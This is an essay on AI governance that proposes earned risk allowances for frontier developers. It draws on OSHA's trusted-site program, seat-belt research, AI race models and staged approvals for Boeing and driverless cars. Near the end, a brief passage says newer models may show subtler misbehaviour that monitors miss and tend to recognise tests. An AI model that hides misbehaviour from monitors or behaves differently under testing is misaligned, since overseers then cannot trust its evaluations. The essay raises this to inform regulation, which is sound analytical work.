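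Removing a site from a program for trusted firms needs a deadline and a named decision-maker. OSHA's current procedure comes close. If OSHA issues citations after a work-related death, its regional office must meet the company and then either explain why the site should stay or begin removing it. The site has 30 days to appeal to the head of OSHA. But a site that OSHA removes must wait three years to reapply, while one that withdraws to avoid removal can return one year after the enforcement case closes, so a company that expects to lose has a reason to withdraw. An AI regulator could remove that incentive by applying the longer wait to any company that leaves during an investigation.

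### Legal protection for certified AI developers

Under some proposals, a private body would examine AI developers against agreed standards and certify those that passed. A certified developer would be harder to sue if its system hurt someone. Early drafts of SB 813, California's new law on independent verification, took this approach.

Full immunity is a stronger protection than a rebuttable presumption, because it would block a lawsuit whatever the victim could show. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court starts by assuming that the developer took reasonable care, but the victim can present evidence that it did not. Supporters can argue that either protection gives companies a reason to submit to checks that no law requires, and gives careful companies some certainty about what the courts will expect of them.

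Legal protection for certified firms goes further than OSHA's exemption from routine inspections. If someone dies at a member's workplace, OSHA still investigates and can impose penalties. If a certificate also weakened the consequences of causing harm, certifying an unsafe firm by mistake would remove a safeguard when the public needed it.

Suppose a developer's system has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage for which victims could sue. The expected cost to the developer is $5 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $2.5 million, so the developer would buy it for $2 million. If certification halved the chance that victims would win, the safeguard would save only $1.25 million and the developer would no longer buy it voluntarily. The public would be worse off unless the certifier required that safeguard or others at least as good.

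The threat of a lawsuit may add little deterrence against the largest catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Protection from lawsuits would therefore weaken deterrence most for serious harms that the company could afford to pay for. A regulator could also learn most from these incidents, since lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents.

The older programs suggest several limits on such a deal. A certificate should cover a named version of a model and its safeguards, because the FDA could not infer a product's safety from the quality of its maker. Protection should be rebuttable, and a developer that withheld relevant test results or incidents should lose it. A public authority should be able to suspend a certificate after a serious incident without waiting for the private body that issued it, because that body may be reluctant to admit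 a mistake.

An agency that suspends a firm's exemption from inspections can resume them immediately, but a court may not hear a case until years after the harm. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide whether a certificate that was valid on the day of the accident still protects a developer that investigators later find should never have had one. A reasonable rule would keep the protection if the developer had disclosed everything it knew, and withdraw it otherwise. If the model was available for download, the developer should also lose protection for harms that occur after it learns of a dangerous flaw and fails to warn users.

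## Whether earned permission leads developers to take more risk

A developer that earns a certificate or a larger allowance may then loosen its monitoring, or build something it would earlier have considered too dangerous. Taking more risk because protection has improved or safety has been certified is called risk compensation. It differs from rebound, in which a developer does more of the same work without making that work more dangerous.

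Suppose developer A earns 56.7 points under the performance-weighted rule and grows from 40 units of activity to 56.7. At 1.0 point per unit, its risk rises from 40 points to 56.7, all of it rebound. If A also relaxes its monitoring because it has passed its assessment, and its risk intensity rises to 1.3 points per unit, its risk reaches 73.7 points. The extra 17 points come from risk compensation. A regulator that detected the higher intensity would make A shrink to about 44 units to stay within its allowance, so the budget limits risk compensation only to the extent that the regulator can detect it.

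Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which someone takes more risk because others will bear the harm. An AI developer could face both problems, since most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the company.

### Seat belts and careless driving

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel better protected drive less carefully. He studied the safety features that US law began to require in new cars in the 1960s and concluded that they saved some occupants but led to more accidents and pedestrian deaths, leaving total road deaths about the same.

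Later researchers tested this argument. A seat belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for this effect in all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly every state adopted a seat belt law in those years, but at different times, so the researchers could compare states before and after a law while allowing for national trends.

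Seat-belt laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points when police could stop drivers just for not wearing one, and by about 11 when police could fine them only after stopping them for another offence. As belt use rose, deaths inside cars fell, and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not rise significantly. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the US government's estimate of 5,536. If more careless driving explained part of that gap, deaths among people outside cars should have risen too.

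Some earlier studies found strong risk compensation because they ignored the reasons people wear seat belts. Drivers are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. When Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use caused by new laws, the apparent effect on people outside cars was no longer statistically significant.

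*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. The stricter laws cut deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no significant rise in deaths outside cars. A few alternative calculations did show one, including some that gave populous states more weight. Some drivers may therefore take slightly more risk, but the evidence suggests an effect far smaller than the complete offset that Peltzman reported.

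### When safer technology invites bolder use

The road evidence shows that better protection does not automatically make people reckless, but it cannot show how a company would use a larger risk allowance earned as a reward. The allowance is meant to let a developer do more, whereas a seat belt law does not permit anyone to drive faster. The developer's managers also decide deliberately how to use the allowance, under pressure from competitors. Other people would suffer most of the harm, whereas a careless driver may die in the crash.

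Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a closer case, in which rival states can deploy a powerful technology before they know how to make it safe. They found that if the rivals hold back from the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may reduce total danger by less than expected, or even increase it.

Suppose a company can release a weak system with a 2% chance of disaster or a strong one with a 10% chance. It would accept up to five extra percentage points of risk for the strong system's commercial advantage, but the difference is eight points, so it releases the weak one. Safety researchers then cut the strong system's risk to 6%. The difference is now only four points, so the company switches, and the public's risk rises from 2% to 6%. The public ends up safer than at the start only if researchers get the strong system's risk below 2%. If the company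 had recklessly released the strong system from the start, the same research would have cut the public's risk from 10% to 6%.

A risk allowance would discourage the switch, because the strong system would use three times as many points. But if the same safety research also earned the company a larger allowance, the company might have enough points to switch anyway.

### Rewarding the safer racer

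Models of AI races can also show how a reward affects the other developers. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model two teams racing to develop a dominant AI system. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Following them reduces the team's payoff by *c* and limits its speed to 1, while ignoring them brings no such reduction and gives a speed of *s* > 1.

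In each round, the teams share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. If only one team is safe, it earns *b* ÷ (*s* + 1) − *c*, and its rival earns *sb* ÷ (*s* + 1). The winner also gets a large prize, which the teams split if they tie. With probability *p*, an unsafe team that wins or ties suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

When the prize is much larger than the earnings from each round, only *s* and *p* matter. The table shows the average prize money per round if unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of disaster. The prize is worth 100 per round to a safe team that wins it alone.

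| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team earns | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team earns | 60 | 30 |

Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones, but each team does better by ignoring precautions, whatever its rival does. Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful, and derive two thresholds:

both teams do better if both are safe when p > 1 − 1/s

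safe behaviour tends to spread when p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that teams learn to be safe without any incentive. Below 33%, both teams find the extra speed worth the danger. Between 33% and 78%, private and social interests conflict, because both teams would gain from safety but tend to abandon it.

Han and colleagues then let safe teams reward each other. A team that gives a reward slows itself down and speeds up a safe partner. A rewarding strategy tends to beat an unsafe one when:

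p > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s)

If a team gives up 1.5 units of speed to give its partner 3, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. Teams can also punish an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed to slow it down. Where interests conflict, punishment generally works at least as well as rewards. Rewards do better only when the team gives up a lot of speed and its partner gains much more, as in this example.

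When the danger is low, punishment can suppress fast development that would benefit everyone. Rewards do not have this effect, so Han and colleagues consider them safer when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. They prefer punishment when the danger is clearly high.

That advice is less convincing for catastrophic risk. In the model, a disaster harms only the unsafe team, so a low *p* can make recklessness socially useful. If the disaster also hurt the public, precautions could be worth taking at a much lower probability. In the model, a safe team also has no disaster risk however fast it goes, so rewarding it with speed adds no danger, whereas Developer A adds a point of risk with every extra unit of activity.

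### When a subsidy makes rivals less careful

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reach a more worrying result. Developers in their model buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, but it can also make safety harder to achieve. If a disaster happens, everyone suffers and nobody wins. Each developer's expected payoff is:

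payoff = (chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × its cost) − spending on compute

In the model, a regulator that sells cheaper compute to the more careful developer often makes a disaster more likely if that developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival. The subsidised developer may spend more on safety, but the rival falls behind and may cut corners to stay competitive.

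A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. If one developer gets compute so cheaply that others can hardly compete, that developer no longer has to race and can put its resources into safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. If better performance were valuable even without a rival, the favoured developer might keep pursuing it. A regulator using such a subsidy would also have to concentrate the industry in one company and trust that it had chosen the right one.

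The result also depends on what "safety-conscious" means. In the main version of the model, a careful developer believes that safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising the careful developer then works better than subsidising its rival if the difference in beliefs is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, but not always if any developer can cause one. If a careful developer is instead one that expects a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer, because the careful one will not cut as many corners in response. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them in general.

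The two models disagree because they describe different rewards and different rivals.

| | Han and colleagues | Jensen and colleagues | Earned risk allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for the reward | Safe conduct | None | Evidence of low risk |
| What the reward provides | Speed without extra danger | Cheaper compute for safety or performance | Permission to create more risk |
| Who suffers a disaster | The unsafe team | Everyone | Everyone |
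| How a rival can respond | Copy a more successful strategy | Spend less on safety | Cut corners if the regulator cannot see or stop it |

An enforced risk budget would block part of the harmful response that Jensen and colleagues describe. If A received more points and D cut corners to keep up, D's risk intensity would rise and D would have to do less. But a foreign developer outside the budget could cut corners without having to do less, and so could a covered developer that hid its shortcuts. Regulators should therefore be more cautious about large rewards if the budget leaves out serious competitors.

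An experiment with human players supports the concern about rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 participants in two-player races. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more right away but raised the player's chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

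Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Their opponent's previous move mattered more. The odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one, in a model that also accounted for race position and first moves. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only marginally significant in one model and not significant in another.

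The researchers had not planned these analyses, and the players risked their own winnings, not other people's lives. Still, the pattern suggests that a steep performance weight could make trailing developers more reckless just as their allowances shrink.

### Whether developers would slow down together

Rivals do not always race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, which is faster than safety research advances. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research.

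In the simplest version, where the hazard is constant whenever either firm is ahead of safety, two firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together when:

yearly hazard > (1 − g) × profit growth

Here profit growth is the yearly rate at which profits rise if both firms race, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed. With profit growth of 20% and *g* at 0.6, firms prefer joint pacing only if the yearly hazard exceeds 8%. If *g* rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to 4%, because firms can grow faster without outpacing safety progress. Even 4% is about 40,000 risk points, so profit-seeking companies might race at risk levels far above any budget the public would accept.

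Even firms that would prefer to pace together may race, because each may fear that the other will. Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and pacing can be stable at intermediate levels of danger. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is another reason to require prompt reports on internal models.

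Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. Gan estimates that if the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that best serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%.

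These are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed pace. The comparison still shows why safety checks alone may not slow a race. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such audits can lower risk by encouraging safety work, but they don't change how much each lab gains from going faster.

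In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying new capabilities. In the main scenario, also cutting capability research lowers that chance by less than one more percentage point, but that scenario allows no more than 12 months of delay. A developer could therefore make real safety progress without slowing down, though far less than the longer slowdown achieves in the racing model.

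### Developers' own conditions for scaling

Many developers have promised to make some of their growth conditional on safety. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies. Nine set capability thresholds that trigger stronger protection, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

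These frameworks resemble an earned allowance because a developer must improve its protections before taking the next step. But the developer judges whether it has met the conditions and can rewrite them, and nothing limits how much it does at an approved level.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The race models suggest why such a promise is hard to keep. A company that stops alone bears the full commercial cost, and Gan finds that its rivals slow down only partly in response. This implies that one company's pause would have reduced total risk much less than a common rule would have.

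The change still does harm, because a promise to stop gives staff and outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and dropping it makes similar promises from other companies less credible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. An enforceable budget would remove part of the difficulty of slowing down, because a developer that ran out of points would know that its covered rivals faced the same limit.

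### Aircraft and driverless cars

Regulators already let companies expand in stages. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel during repairs and not replaced its four bolts. Later that month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, limiting output to 38 aircraft a month.

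Boeing and the FAA agreed to track indicators such as hours spent on rework, parts shortages and unfinished jobs that moved down the assembly line. These indicators were closely related to the accident, because out-of-sequence repairs create more chances to forget a bolt. In October 2025, after inspectors reviewed the production lines, the FAA let Boeing increase output to 42 aircraft a month, a rise of about 11%. Boeing said it planned to raise the monthly rate further by about five aircraft at a time, at least six months apart.

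The FAA also returned some of Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing final safety certificates for some new planes. This let FAA inspectors compare aircraft that Boeing had certified with those they had checked themselves.

The cap did not restrict Boeing for most of that time. Output fell well below 38 in 2024, partly because of a strike, and did not return to that level until 2025. The case therefore cannot show whether a company becomes careless when it earns permission to expand, but it shows that a regulator can hold back a company with a large backlog of orders until evidence from the factory improves.

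California permits driverless cars in stages. A company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, test without one and deploy cars to the public. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

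On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. A regulator can act that quickly only if the company gives it the evidence.

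Waymo kept expanding and began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

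At the time, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But no one could tell from that average how the cars would behave in an unusual freeway closure. The restriction applied only where the problem had appeared, so Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

### Why evidence may not carry over to a larger system

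An AI developer that earns a larger allowance may use it to build a different system, whereas Boeing's 42nd aircraft each month has the same design as the other 41. If an attack requires five steps and a model has a 20% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. A larger model with three times the chance at each step, 60%, would have a 7.8% chance of completing the attack, which is 243 times as high.

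Safeguards may also weaken as the model improves. A monitor that could interpret everything the old model did may miss subtler misbehaviour by the new one, and newer models tend to be better at recognising tests. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as its use grows, because more copies can interact in ways that testers never saw and more people will depend on it when something goes wrong.

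A risk budget should therefore distinguish between running more copies of an assessed system and building a more capable one. Gan's models similarly separate the risk of operating a model for another month from the risk of taking another step in capability. A could use its extra 16.7 points to serve more customers with its existing model. To train a stronger one, it would need fresh evidence about the new model, and the regulator would deduct points at a cautious default rate until that evidence was ready.

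### How to let a developer expand

Small steps limit the damage from a mistaken approval. Suppose A's extra activity creates 4.0 points of risk per unit, not 1.0, and the regulator takes six months to find out. Adding all 16.7 units at once would create about 25 unrecorded points in that time, while adding only four units would create six.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) provides a theoretical argument for this approach. In its model, people learn about a technology by using more of it and by waiting, and the company may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. A cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as it learns, gives the best worst-case result. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The model assumes that growth is irreversible, which makes caution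 more valuable, and that the regulator can enforce the cap.

The regulator then needs a waiting period long enough to notice a problem. Suppose A normally has 12 serious near misses a year, and its expansion doubles that rate. If the regulator waited three months and investigated after six or more near misses, it would catch the change about 55% of the time. Waiting six months and investigating after ten or more would raise that to 76%. If the rate had not changed, either rule would still trigger an investigation about 8% of the time. But developers may replace a model within six months, so the regulator should also test directly for the most serious problems instead of waiting for them to appear.

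If the evidence is not ready when a waiting period ends, the developer should stay at its current level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a scenario in which safety research must cut the final model's monthly hazard by a factor of 57 to keep it below a fixed ceiling. Nobody can promise both to stay below that ceiling and to meet a deadline without knowing how productive the research will be.

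Reversing an expansion has to be quick and limited to the activity that caused concern, as it was for Waymo. The regulator and developer should agree on the triggers for reversal before the expansion, when neither has much to lose by being strict. The developer should also keep the previous approved version running until the waiting period for its replacement is over. If hospitals have moved to a new model and the old one is gone, a regulator may hesitate to switch the new one off even after a serious incident.
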